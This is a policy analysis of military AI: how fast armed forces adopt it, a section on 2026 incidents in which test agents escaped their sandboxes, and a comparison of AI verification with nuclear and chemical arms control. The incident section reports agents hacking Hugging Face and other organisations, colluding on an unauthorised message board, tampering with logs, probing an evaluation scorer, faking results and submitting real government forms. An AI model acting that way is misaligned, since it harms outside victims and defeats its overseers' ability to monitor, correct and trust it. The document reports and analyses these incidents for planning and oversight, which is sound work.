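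The article is equally critical of people who underrate AI. Several studies had found that off-the-shelf language models escalated unpredictably in imaginary crises and often used nuclear weapons. In the article's own counter-study, simple instructions, such as telling the model to be cautious, significantly reduced the escalation. That is a fair objection to the earlier studies, but it also gives a commander a reason to worry, because a model that responds so strongly to a short phrase might also escalate in response to a badly chosen one.

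### What a lead of a few months is worth

Some assessments put openly available Chinese models three to six months behind the best American ones, while the research institute Epoch AI puts the gap closer to seven months. The Cipher Brief calls such a lead almost meaningless in military terms, because armed forces take years to absorb AI. Suppose one country gets a model now and needs three years to train its forces and connect their equipment. A rival that gets an equal model six months later, but needs only two years, will be ready six months earlier.

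The calculation works only if the rival's model is good enough for the job. It would be wrong for a task that only the newest model can do and that a small team can carry out alone. A security specialist told the same outlet that the gap is also uncertain, because China has models it does not release.

### Drones and targeting in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the best available test of how fast an army can adopt AI under pressure. Brave1, a Ukrainian government-backed technology accelerator, invites foreign companies to try their weapons in combat and sends them performance data in real time. The companies avoid waiting months for test permits, but any failures can harm Ukrainian soldiers and civilians. *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (Sullivan, 2026) cites the scheme as evidence that armed forces adopt AI much faster than businesses do.

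The evidence covers how quickly companies can test and change a product, but not how often the products hit their targets. Claims about the hit rates of AI-guided drones come largely from people who make or fly them and have good reason to report their best results. A fair test would compare the same type of drone with and without the software, against similar targets and under the same jamming. Even a large improvement in hit rates might not change the course of the war, because both armies soon find countermeasures.

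Ukraine's rapid adoption of AI in drones is not strong evidence against the slow view. Software that guides a drone through its last few hundred metres is a narrow invention and, like the early submarine, needs few specialists. Reorganising a whole army around shared data is a bigger job. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that Ukraine had shown how to use AI in drone operations, an area where the United States was still learning. Since the United States makes the best models, this suggests that better models alone are not enough.

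### The Maven Smart System

Maven began in April 2017 as a project to analyse drone video. In March 2026 the Deputy Secretary of Defense ordered that it become a "program of record", with a protected place in the Pentagon's long-term budget. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* put the number of active users at more than 20,000 around then. In September, Harper (2026) reported more than 100,000 users in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands, according to Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. If the two counts measure the same thing, Maven took nine years to reach its first 20,000 users and six months to add another 80,000, so people can cite its history as evidence of either slow or fast change.

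The closest thing to a measured benefit is a comparison of staff numbers. With about 20 people, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps reportedly matched the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell in the invasion of Iraq. Even if that figure is generous, the saving in staff is very large, though some of it must come from better computers, sensors and networks since 2003. The comparison also covers only the number of targets, not whether they were the right ones.

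The figures for Maven in the 2026 war with Iran also measure output. A senior intelligence official put Maven's capacity at 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, or 24,000 a day, but Tom's Hardware reports that American forces used it to process about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Defence officials claimed that more than 2,000 targets were identified and struck in the first 96 hours, according to UA.News' *US Marine Corps opens Maven to all units*. The total for the war passed 13,000 targets, and AI helped to plan operations, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026).

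Several recommendations may concern the same target, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that something other than finding targets limited the pace of strikes, perhaps the supply of aircraft and missiles or the time officers needed to approve strikes. Executive Gov's *Cameron Stanley: Pentagon Finding More Uses for Maven* reports that Stanley, who directs the Pentagon's AI office, said the war had shown a need for a clearer view of munitions stocks. People who expect AI to change military power slowly would predict this, because when AI speeds up one step, forces still have to wait for the next.

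None of these figures shows how many targets Maven identified correctly, how many the staff would have found without it, or how the strikes affected the outcome of the war. Sullivan reports that AI helped Israeli forces in Gaza go from identifying 50 targets a year to 100 a day, but the accuracy of those systems also remains unknown and hotly disputed. People also misidentify targets, and military researchers traced about half of civilian harm incidents between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification. A useful study would therefore compare the software's errors with those of the staff it replaces.

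### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon's chatbot platform spread faster still. It had 80,000 users at its launch in December 2025 and 1.5 million daily users by June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). In one week in September, more than two million people used it (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*), about two thirds of the department's staff. The daily and weekly counts cannot be combined to measure growth, but either would be remarkable for a new system in so large an organisation.

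People use GenAI.mil mainly for office work. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* found early users writing memos, slides and award recommendations with it, and some doubted that it could become a "military force multiplier". Officials have also used it to write reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). In February the Pentagon claimed that GenAI.mil was already speeding up operations and decisions, but gave no measurements in the announcement (MeriTalk, *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*). Writing memos faster saves officers time, but the military value depends on how they use that time.

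The Pentagon seems to recognise that access alone is not enough. It has created a task force that sends technical experts to units such as the 82nd Airborne Division to help them change how they work (Collins, 2026, *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation*). Measuring how much faster or better those units plan an operation than similar units without such help would provide evidence that user counts cannot.

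### Reasons to expect faster change

Critics of the slow view point out that a new warship takes a decade, while a software update can reach every computer on a network overnight. GenAI.mil shows that at least access to AI can spread quickly. Sullivan adds that armed forces have stronger reasons to hurry than companies do, because a small advantage can decide a battle, taxpayers cover the cost of failed projects, and secrecy keeps critics away. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four competing AI companies, a hedge few businesses could afford.

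Lawsuits, lost customers and outside critics slow companies down, but they also help them learn when a product has failed. An army without that feedback may adopt AI quickly and take longer to discover that it does not work, so Sullivan's argument is stronger about how quickly armies will use AI than about how quickly their power will grow.

Cyber operations are the most serious exception to the view that AI will change military power slowly. An attacker needs a capable model, some computers and a few skilled people, but not factories or newly trained divisions. Defenders have more to do, because repairing the flaws that a model such as Mythos finds may involve thousands of organisations, some with equipment they can't easily switch off. Slow adoption makes AI more dangerous here because it delays defence more than attack. An attacker still has to reach a particular system and make the attack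 work at the right moment, which can take long preparation.

AI may also shorten the delays that slow its adoption. New software can wait up to 18 months for Pentagon permission to run on its networks, and *Cameron Stanley: Pentagon Plans to Bring New Models to GenAI.mil* (Edwards, 2026) reports a trial in which AI agents do part of the paperwork. If, for example, paperwork took 12 of those months and testing took six, cutting the paperwork to one month would reduce the wait to seven. Eliminating the remaining paperwork would save only one more month, so any larger cut would require less testing or better testing.

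In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, written for the Pentagon's National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that AI is already changing military power because it selects the information and options that commanders see. They cite policy documents but offer no measurements. Still, a staff that takes its target list from software has changed how it makes decisions, even if the army has not reorganised, and the change could make those decisions worse.

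### What better models have changed

Recent progress has weakened the claim that AI cannot be trusted with long tasks, at least in software, where the length of task that models can complete has been doubling within months. Lack of specialised data is also less of an obstacle in work with text. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note that language models have made it almost trivial to build a translation program, which once took engineers far more effort. Their figure for working hours is more than two years old, and GenAI.mil's growth is a good reason not to rely on it.

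They also made predictions that better models could prove wrong even if no army reorganised. One is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially those working in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. An intelligence agency could test this by giving a model and its own analysts the same questions about the coming year.

Better AI models leave the other arguments for slow change almost unaffected. They do not replenish missile stocks or provide data from a war that has not happened. Simulations can supply some of that data, but only to the extent that their designers correctly predict what the enemy will do. Troops can reach the OpenAI models under its Pentagon contract only through the cloud, and an enemy would try to cut that connection early in a war. Commanders also have to decide which decisions to let software make, and they learn where it fails by training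 with it.

Planners therefore need more than one timetable for AI. For cyber operations and staff work, a model released this year could matter within months. For air defence, or for an army that wants all its units to fight from shared data, the date by which forces have trained with the system is a better guide than the model's release date.

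## The view that AI systems are a danger whoever owns them

Some people worry that AI systems could escape their owners' control and do great harm that no government ordered. For a planner, this view means that a careless laboratory in California could be as dangerous as one in Beijing. In a 2023 joint statement, several hundred researchers and the chiefs of the main AI companies said that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Wasinger and Yang (2026) cite the statement in *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*, which urges Washington to prepare for the worst case.

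### A danger without an enemy

A threat assessment starts with an actor that has intentions, usually a government or an armed group. France could destroy American cities with its submarine missiles, but American analysts do not list it as a threat because it has no wish to. The method works well for France, but analysts who used it would be just as reassured about a dangerous AI system that belonged to an ally, an American company or the Pentagon itself.

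American institutions divide the work in much the same way. Trump's memorandum of June 2026 told the intelligence agencies to study foreign AI, and the law restricts what they may collect inside the United States. The Justice Department has a new task force on AI, but its founding memo, quoted in National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, addresses deliberate misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. If a company's own software broke into a hospital because of a fault in its training, it is not obvious which of these offices should have anticipated it.

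An analyst could treat the AI system itself as the actor, but its intentions may be a poor guide to the danger it poses. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Fortune (2026) quoted a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's investigation as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents were trying to get a better test score, so an analyst looking for hostility would have found none.

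Planners therefore have to prepare for loss of control, where AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them. Estimates of its likelihood differ widely, even among people who build the systems. Preparing means asking how a system could fail and how soon somebody would notice, which are questions more for a safety engineer than an intelligence analyst.

### Nuclear accidents and laboratory leaks

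Defence establishments have asked such questions about their own weapons for decades. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer later concluded that one simple switch had prevented a nuclear explosion. Studying the Soviet threat would not have revealed that danger. The remedies were safer bombs, rules against anyone handling a weapon alone, and compulsory reports of every mishap.

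Planners also learned that an accident can look like an attack. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other at once about any unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. In November 1979 a training scenario got into the live computers of the American warning centre, and its screens showed a massive Soviet missile strike. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which showed nothing, and called off the alert within minutes. They could do this because those sensors did not depend on the faulty computer.

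The owner of a dangerous system is usually the first to know about an accident and often has the most to lose by reporting it. In 1979, for example, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and Russia's president did not admit the military's part until 1992.

Safety engineers cannot copy these methods unchanged for AI, because an AI agent can search for weak points in its safeguards and a bomb cannot. Suppose three barriers each fail one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million. But an agent that can try each barrier 300 times has about a 95 per cent chance of getting through each one, and about an 86 per cent chance of getting through all three. This assumes that every try has the same chance of success and that nobody notices the earlier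 ones. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a joint guide from the US standards institute and two cyber security agencies, similarly tells developers to expect that agents will often find and exploit weak points.

### The incidents of 2026

AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities by giving them hacking tasks in computer environments meant to be sealed off. OpenAI reported in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that several of its models got around the isolation controls, reached the internet, and compromised parts of both OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. An unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards was mainly responsible.

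Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had shared an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack and also tried to tamper with logs. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, drawing on the investigation, reports that the attack seemed mainly meant to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

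Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days after it ended, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI found out. The company asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face, which had noticed the break-in first, had already done so.

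OpenAI had earlier chances to act. The behaviour behind the attack emerged more than two months beforehand, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, an article on the company's technical report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) found in the same report several warnings that the company had missed or not acted on. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also claims that the guardrails on its released products would have caught the attack. If so, the company watched a highly capable unreleased model less closely than the models it sells.

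Other cases followed. Most of the delays listed in the table are taken from TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga.

| Company | What its agents reached | When | How long until someone noticed or was told |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face and OpenAI's own research systems | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face made it public after three days; OpenAI traced it to its agents after a week |
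| OpenAI | The Medicare portal of Services Australia, a government agency | June | OpenAI told Australia after 84 days |
| Anthropic | Three organisations; malicious software also ran on 15 systems | From April | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July |
| Anthropic | A US State Department website, with 20 incomplete visa applications | May to August | Anthropic told the government itself and disclosed the case publicly in October |
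| Anthropic | Police in Philadelphia, with an invented tip | 18 July | Nobody detected it for 72 days |
| Google | Three companies | May | Google confirmed it after about four months |

Meta also disclosed incidents. The article counts roughly 30 accounts from the four companies between July and October, about half of which involved an outside party, and suggests the real number is over 80. The Decoder reports that METR had documented 44 cases, but METR also counts agents that faked their results, so the totals are not comparable. These counts depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that companies often disclosed incidents weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

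The causes varied, and one was largely human error. Anthropic said that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left machines connected to the internet, though its models had been told they were in an offline simulation. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that in the visa case a practice form failed to load, so the model found the real form and submitted that. The State Department processed none of the applications and said its systems were never compromised.

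### Reporting to government

The owner usually has the best information, so a government needs owners to report quickly. American officials had seen a need to prepare by May 2026, when *AI Incident Management*, a set of slides by Raunak and Cihon (2026), quoted a federal plan to add AI failures to the existing rules for handling emergencies.

After the incidents, the White House began with a voluntary agreement. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised four layers of checks, including internal evaluations, audits by outside firms and reviews by their boards, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Trump called the accord "morally binding". He also said the companies understood that they had to police themselves,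 according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, and Hegseth is a member. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), it adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day countdown to its report to the president. The report is therefore due by about 12 February 2027. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification, but the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting.

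Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, is building the reporting system, which should give the government early warning of breaches and other failures. His appointment brings the warnings close to people who could act on them. But a report that a leading American model is unsafe would make his other job, speeding up the Pentagon's use of AI, harder.

Whether companies will have to report is still undecided. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that Clayton cited the visa applications as a reason to consider a legal duty to do so. The task force's charter includes studying such a duty, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. In mid-November Michael was still reporting progress on standards.

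The task force also wants victims to come forward, which makes sense given that Hugging Face was the first to notice the July attack. Geller reports in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* that it has encouraged regulators not to punish companies whose defences AI overwhelms. This helps only victims who know they have been attacked. A 2015 federal law that protects companies when they share information about cyber attacks was also due to expire in December 2026.

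### Logs and independent tests

The quality of a report depends on the records behind it. Many organisations keep their logs for 90 days. If Services Australia did the same, it had six days left to save the evidence when OpenAI told it about the breach. The companies that Google's agents entered would probably have been too late to save theirs. The agencies' guide asks developers for time-stamped logs that nobody can secretly alter and that are detailed enough to reconstruct what an agent did. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* predicts that courts and insurers will treat the guide as a benchmark, although it is voluntary.

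Outsiders also need to see the logs. In the Hugging Face case, three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's premises (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They took no payment from OpenAI, though they used about $400,000 of its computing credits, and they stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. However, OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, as Fortune (2026) reported. The troubling behaviour had begun in May, so their assignment did not cover how it developed, which was the most useful question for preventing another incident. METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review such investigations, run the models themselves and examine the training data.

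Independent testing before an accident is weaker still in the United States. The responsible centre, CAISSI, has $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The accord may partly fill the gap. Its signatories agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Having auditors work for the companies they check can succeed, as it does in accounting, if the auditors must also report serious faults to the government.

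### Who acts, and how to tell an accident from an attack

In 1979 the officers at the warning centre knew whose job it was to check the alarm, but a company whose agent escapes today could report it to several authorities. The guide suggests sending details of the failure to CAISSI and the National Security Agency, while existing law may require separate reports to CISA or the police. The guide leaves shutting down the agent to the company. The Super Intelligence Force could become the body that receives a warning and acts on it, but so far it is an advisory group that is due to write a report. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that Congress has not authorised the group.

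The guide does offer a way to classify incidents. In a "control incident", an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's rules and that neither the operator nor an enemy directed. If a spy hijacks the agent, the guide counts its actions as instructed and treats the case as an attack. The distinction is sensible, but applying it takes evidence that perhaps only the operator has. For several days in July, Hugging Face knew that someone had broken in but not who. If the victim had been a power company during a crisis over Taiwan, officials might have spent those days suspecting China.

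A government could also attack a rival and claim that its agent had escaped. To test the claim, the victim would need the operator's logs, or records of its own good enough to contradict the story. The United States and China could make such a claim through the channel for AI incidents they announced in September, but the channel gives them no way to check it.

### How much failed tests should worry a planner

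Sceptics can fairly object that these were mistakes in testing, several of them under reduced safeguards, and did modest harm. Safety tests are meant to reveal faults before customers encounter them. Nobody is known to have died, and twenty unprocessed visa forms are far less serious than a hydrogen bomb in a field. On this argument, companies should fix their test environments and defence planners should return their attention to missiles.

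The harm was modest in good part because the agents were trying to get test scores and complete forms. The same failure of containment would matter far more if the task involved a weapon or a military network. Hegseth's target for fielding new models is 30 days, whereas Anthropic took 72 days to discover that one of its models had contacted the police. A fault of that kind could reach the armed forces well before the model's maker knew about it. Even rare faults would add up. If two million people at the Pentagon each gave an agent one task a day, and one task in a million went wrong, there would be about two incidents every day.

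The sceptics are right that the incidents fall short of full loss of control. The agents acted outside human direction, but the public accounts do not describe people noticing, trying to stop them and failing. The evidence therefore supports preparing for accidents more strongly than it supports expecting a catastrophe. Nuclear safety officers studied near misses without waiting for an explosion, and the agencies ask companies in their guide to share their own near misses. An agent that kept working after its operators had tried to shut it down would be a much more serious warning, and under the present voluntary system the government might not hear about it for months.

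## How AI compares with nuclear, chemical and cyber capabilities

Many proposed remedies for AI are modelled on those for older weapons. For example, the plan to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage draws on nuclear deterrence, and the case for compulsory incident reports draws on nuclear safety. Such a remedy will work only if AI shares whatever feature of the older weapon made the remedy work.

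### How planning works for the three older classes

Nuclear planners estimate how many missiles, bombers and submarines a rival has, work out how many of their own would survive a first strike, and build enough to retaliate. Treaties then limit the numbers. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how slowly this system developed. American planners first tried to preserve their lead, then considered using nuclear weapons first, and later turned to survivable second-strike forces. Arms control came only after both sides had made the balance unstable by adding warheads and improving their defences. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

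Nine states have nuclear weapons today. To keep others from building them, inspectors concentrate on the nuclear material. Allison and Herzog (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that enriching uranium or separating plutonium takes large plants or gives off detectable traces, whereas a small laboratory can assemble the weapon. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) therefore uses seals, cameras and visits to account for material at declared sites. It largely missed a big secret programme in Iraq before 1991, after which many countries accepted wider inspections.

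Governments deal with chemical weapons mainly through a ban. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, members declare their stocks, destroy them under inspection and open their chemical industries to checks. By 2023 they had destroyed all 72,304 tonnes they had declared. Armies still buy masks, protective suits, detectors and antidotes in case someone breaks the ban. This equipment also supports the ban, because an attacker gains much less by using gas against troops who are ready for it.

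Cyber planners have almost nothing to count, because a cyber weapon usually consists of knowledge of a flaw in someone's software and a program that exploits it. If a general shows the weapon to a rival as a deterrent, the rival can repair the flaw, which may also happen after the weapon is first used. Planners therefore keep these weapons hidden and expect them to stop working eventually. Since 2018, US Cyber Command has also operated against rivals' hackers daily in peacetime, rather than waiting for an attack.

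### AI beside the other three

| Question | Nuclear | Chemical | Cyber | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can planners count it? | Yes, especially missiles and launchers | Yes, in tonnes, if the owner declares it | No | Chips and large data centres, roughly; copies of a model, no |
| Does it have a physical signature? | Strong: radiation and large plants | Moderate: plants and chemical traces | Almost none | Buildings and power use for the largest systems; none for a model on a drive |
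| Who owns it? | Nine governments | Governments own the weapons, companies most of the plants | Governments, criminals and companies | Mostly companies |
| How fast does it spread? | Nine states in 80 years | Slowly, though the chemistry is old | Sometimes within days of first use | Rivals may catch up in months; a thief can copy a model in hours |
| Can the victim identify the attacker? | Usually | Often, after laboratory work | Sometimes, after weeks or months | Depends on how the attacker uses it; an accident can look like an attack |
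| Does a defence exist? | Little apart from deterrence | Masks, suits, detectors and antidotes | Yes, with constant repair | Depends on how the attacker uses it |
| Can inspectors verify an agreement? | Yes, for launchers and declared material | Largely, with gaps | Hardly | Possibly for chips; hardly for what a model does |
| What is its civilian value? | Electricity and medicine | Very large, often from the same chemicals | Similar skills and tools protect networks | Very large, from the same models |

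AI has no single match in the table. Its hardware is most like nuclear material, because it is costly, physical and concentrated in a few places. A finished model is more like a cyber weapon, because anyone with a copy has the complete model. AI's civilian uses are most like those of industrial chemistry.

Companies own most AI, whereas governments built the bomb, as critics of nuclear comparisons often point out. The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that private ownership need not prevent an agreement. Britain's national authority for the convention deals with about 350 organisations each year, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, and the law obliges them to provide information and admit inspectors. A government that signed an AI agreement could bind its companies in the same way.

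The table gives no general answer for AI on attribution or defence, because both depend on how the AI is used. No equipment protects an army against AI in general, in the way that masks protect against nerve gas whoever makes it. Defenders need jammers and guns against a drone guided by AI, and repaired software against malicious code written by AI.

Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, adapts two measures from the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe to explain why some technologies are hard to monitor. The first is how easily outsiders can tell civilian from military use. The second is how deeply a technology is built into the civilian and military sectors, because inspectors who examine a deeply embedded technology may also learn military secrets. General-purpose models are hard to monitor by both measures. Hickey finds it difficult to tell civilian from military use at every stage,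 from training data to deployment, and considers compute the most promising input to monitor.

### Whether AI is the hardest case so far

In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper, Dasdan (2025) compares AI with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons on eight dimensions: strategic value, how easily civilian and military uses can be separated, verification, reputation, cost of entry, substitutes, time, and whether economic and military motives coincide. Dasdan ranks AI worst on all eight and therefore expects governments to find it harder to control than any weapon they have limited so far.

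The eight dimensions overlap, which makes the result look more one-sided than it is. Strategic value, separability and coinciding motives all largely reflect the fact that the same AI makes money and helps armies. Dasdan also calls AI development "fundamentally unverifiable", but later treats tracking chips and data centres as a partial means of enforcement. Dasdan has good reason to doubt that tracking will last, since developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less hardware. But that makes a limit on hardware temporary rather than impossible to check.

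The argument about time is weaker. Dasdan counts 68 years from the emergence of chemical weapons to their control, and 26 for nuclear weapons. The first count starts in 1925, when governments agreed in Geneva to ban the use of poison gas, ten years after its first large-scale use. The paper dates modern deep learning to 2012, so a 26-year interval would end in 2038. Diplomats may not have that long, but the historical intervals mostly show how long earlier negotiators took, not how long negotiators can safely take now.

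Dasdan also cites the rapid growth of drone production in Ukraine as evidence that competition defeats restraint. Russia and Ukraine were already at war and had no agreement to limit drones, so this is weak evidence about whether a peacetime agreement would hold. Dasdan argues more convincingly that an army that gave up nerve gas could still use artillery, whereas a country that gave up advanced AI would lose economic growth as well as military power. Governments are therefore more likely to accept narrow limits on AI than broad ones.

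### Telling the SS-20 from the SS-25

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The ban covered the Soviet SS-20, which carried three warheads, but not the SS-25, an intercontinental missile with one. The Soviet Union assembled both at the same plant, in Votkinsk, and planned to convert some SS-20 bases for the SS-25. American negotiators feared that a sealed SS-25 canister might conceal an SS-20.

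Article VI of the U.S. State Department's text of the *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* allows each side to produce one type of permitted missile with a stage "outwardly similar to, but not interchangeable with" a stage of a banned one. The provision covers only one stage, and inspectors could tell the stages apart by measuring them, so Fujimoto and Benz overstate the similarity when they call the two missiles "externally identical".

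The two governments agreed on several checks:

- **At the factory:** American inspectors could watch the gates around the clock for up to 13 years. They used an X-ray scanner to measure the length and diameter of a missile's second stage, as FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, records in its copy of an official history. Eight times a year they could also choose a canister at random and look inside.
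- **At the bases:** inspectors arrived at short notice and measured neutrons outside the canisters. They compared the readings with benchmarks they had taken from both types of missile in 1989. If a reading differed from the benchmark by more than 50 per cent, the Soviet side had to open the canister. The inspectors could also have one canister opened at random whatever the readings showed, according to FAS's *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*.
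- **On paper:** each side updated its figures every six months. A canister of the kind used to launch a banned missile counted as a missile unless its owner proved otherwise.

A crude neutron measurement was enough because three similar warheads emit roughly three times as many neutrons as one, a difference far outside the 50 per cent margin. Inspectors could learn how many warheads a missile carried without seeing how they worked.

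Opening canisters at random suited missiles because a country that cheated would have needed many of them. If one in ten canisters leaving the factory had held an SS-20, eight random openings a year would have had a 57 per cent chance of finding at least one within a year and a 92 per cent chance within three years. A single hidden missile would probably have escaped detection, but it would hardly have changed the balance between two countries with thousands of warheads.

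The checks also needed political will. Lifflander (2015) recounts that in March 1990 a missile left Votkinsk during a dispute over whether the American scanner was ready for use. The Americans modified the equipment to meet Soviet concerns, and it was working by the end of the month. The two countries eliminated 2,692 missiles in all. The treaty collapsed much later over a different weapon, a Russian ground-launched cruise missile. Washington repeatedly declared that missile a violation from 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The inspection rights had ended more than a decade earlier.

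### The equivalent check on a data centre or model

Inspectors outside a data centre could estimate its power use and perhaps its number of chips, and from these how large a model its owner could train there. They could then check a limit on the size of training runs, much as inspectors used neutrons to check the number of warheads in a sealed canister. These estimates would not help them check a ban on training models for weapons research, because such training can use the same buildings and chips as any other.

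Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no counterpart to the neutron test, since no method can reliably detect harmful behaviour before it happens. They are right about behaviour, but the neutron test did not predict behaviour either. It detected a crude difference that both governments had agreed to test for. A counterpart for AI would need a similar difference, large enough to detect despite measurement errors and simple enough for rivals to accept. Training compute is the best candidate so far, although negotiators would have to lower the limit as developers became more efficient.

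Checking a finished model would be harder. Inspectors could put agreed test questions to it in a sealed room without copying the weights, just as the neutron detector left the warhead design secret. But the owner could present a weaker model, or train the real one further after the inspectors left. The owner could also cheat by hiding a single copy and making more from it at any time. Running many copies would still take many chips, which is another reason to count hardware.

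### A chemical plant with lawful uses

The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with a problem closer to AI's, because many dangerous chemicals have ordinary uses. It counts any toxic chemical intended for a weapon as a chemical weapon, whether or not it is listed. Three lists, called schedules, identify the chemicals that need most attention from inspectors. The convention also covers other chemical plants above certain levels of output, such as 200 tonnes a year of many common organic chemicals.

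Thiodiglycol is an ingredient in inks and dyes, but an army can also use it to make mustard gas. A plant that uses enough of it must report the quantities to its government, which passes them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Suppose the plant received 100 tonnes in a year, used 60 in dye and has 10 in its tanks. The owner would have to explain what happened to the other 30. Inspectors can compare the records with the equipment and take samples.

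Inspectors could draw up a similar balance for computing. The owner would declare each large job, and inspectors would compare the total with what the chips could have done. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second. Over a year they could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. If the declared jobs accounted for only 85 per cent, the missing 15 per cent would be about 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations. That is 19 times the training computation above which European law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. To rule out a hidden training run as large as that threshold, inspectors would have to account for all but about 0.8 per cent of the data centre's capacity.

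Idle chips and failed jobs would make it difficult to account precisely for computing use, and the operator keeps most of the records. Chemical weapons inspectors can get independent evidence from physical samples. The OPCW (2026) reported that samples from a site in Syria that inspectors visited in November 2025 showed signs of nerve agents. A computing job leaves no such residue, so inspectors would need tamper-resistant records made while the job was running.

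The Syrian case also shows the limits of declarations. Interviews with experts from the country's former national authority led inspectors to visit a military base near Aleppo in January 2026 to assess 75 undeclared cylinders that could count as chemical weapons. Governments trying to check an AI agreement may need such insiders even more.

Routine reporting is also imperfect. By the deadline of 31 March 2026, 66 states had declared their relevant activities for 2025, compared with 69 the year before (OPCW, 2026). AI would be easier to inspect in one respect, because far fewer sites can train a frontier model than can produce reportable chemicals.

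### What the nuclear analogy is good for

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The lessons cover the early control of a new technology, strategy between rivals, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ greatly, because it provides concepts and examples of mistakes to avoid, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

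The warnings are the most valuable of the three. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of nuclear technology under the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve the American lead. The lesson for AI is that a country that is behind will reject rules that keep it behind. Spies also stole secrets from the American bomb programme despite very tight security. Toby Ord, one of the writers Hatz reviews, concludes that developers should not postpone safety research in the belief that secrecy will give them time for it later.

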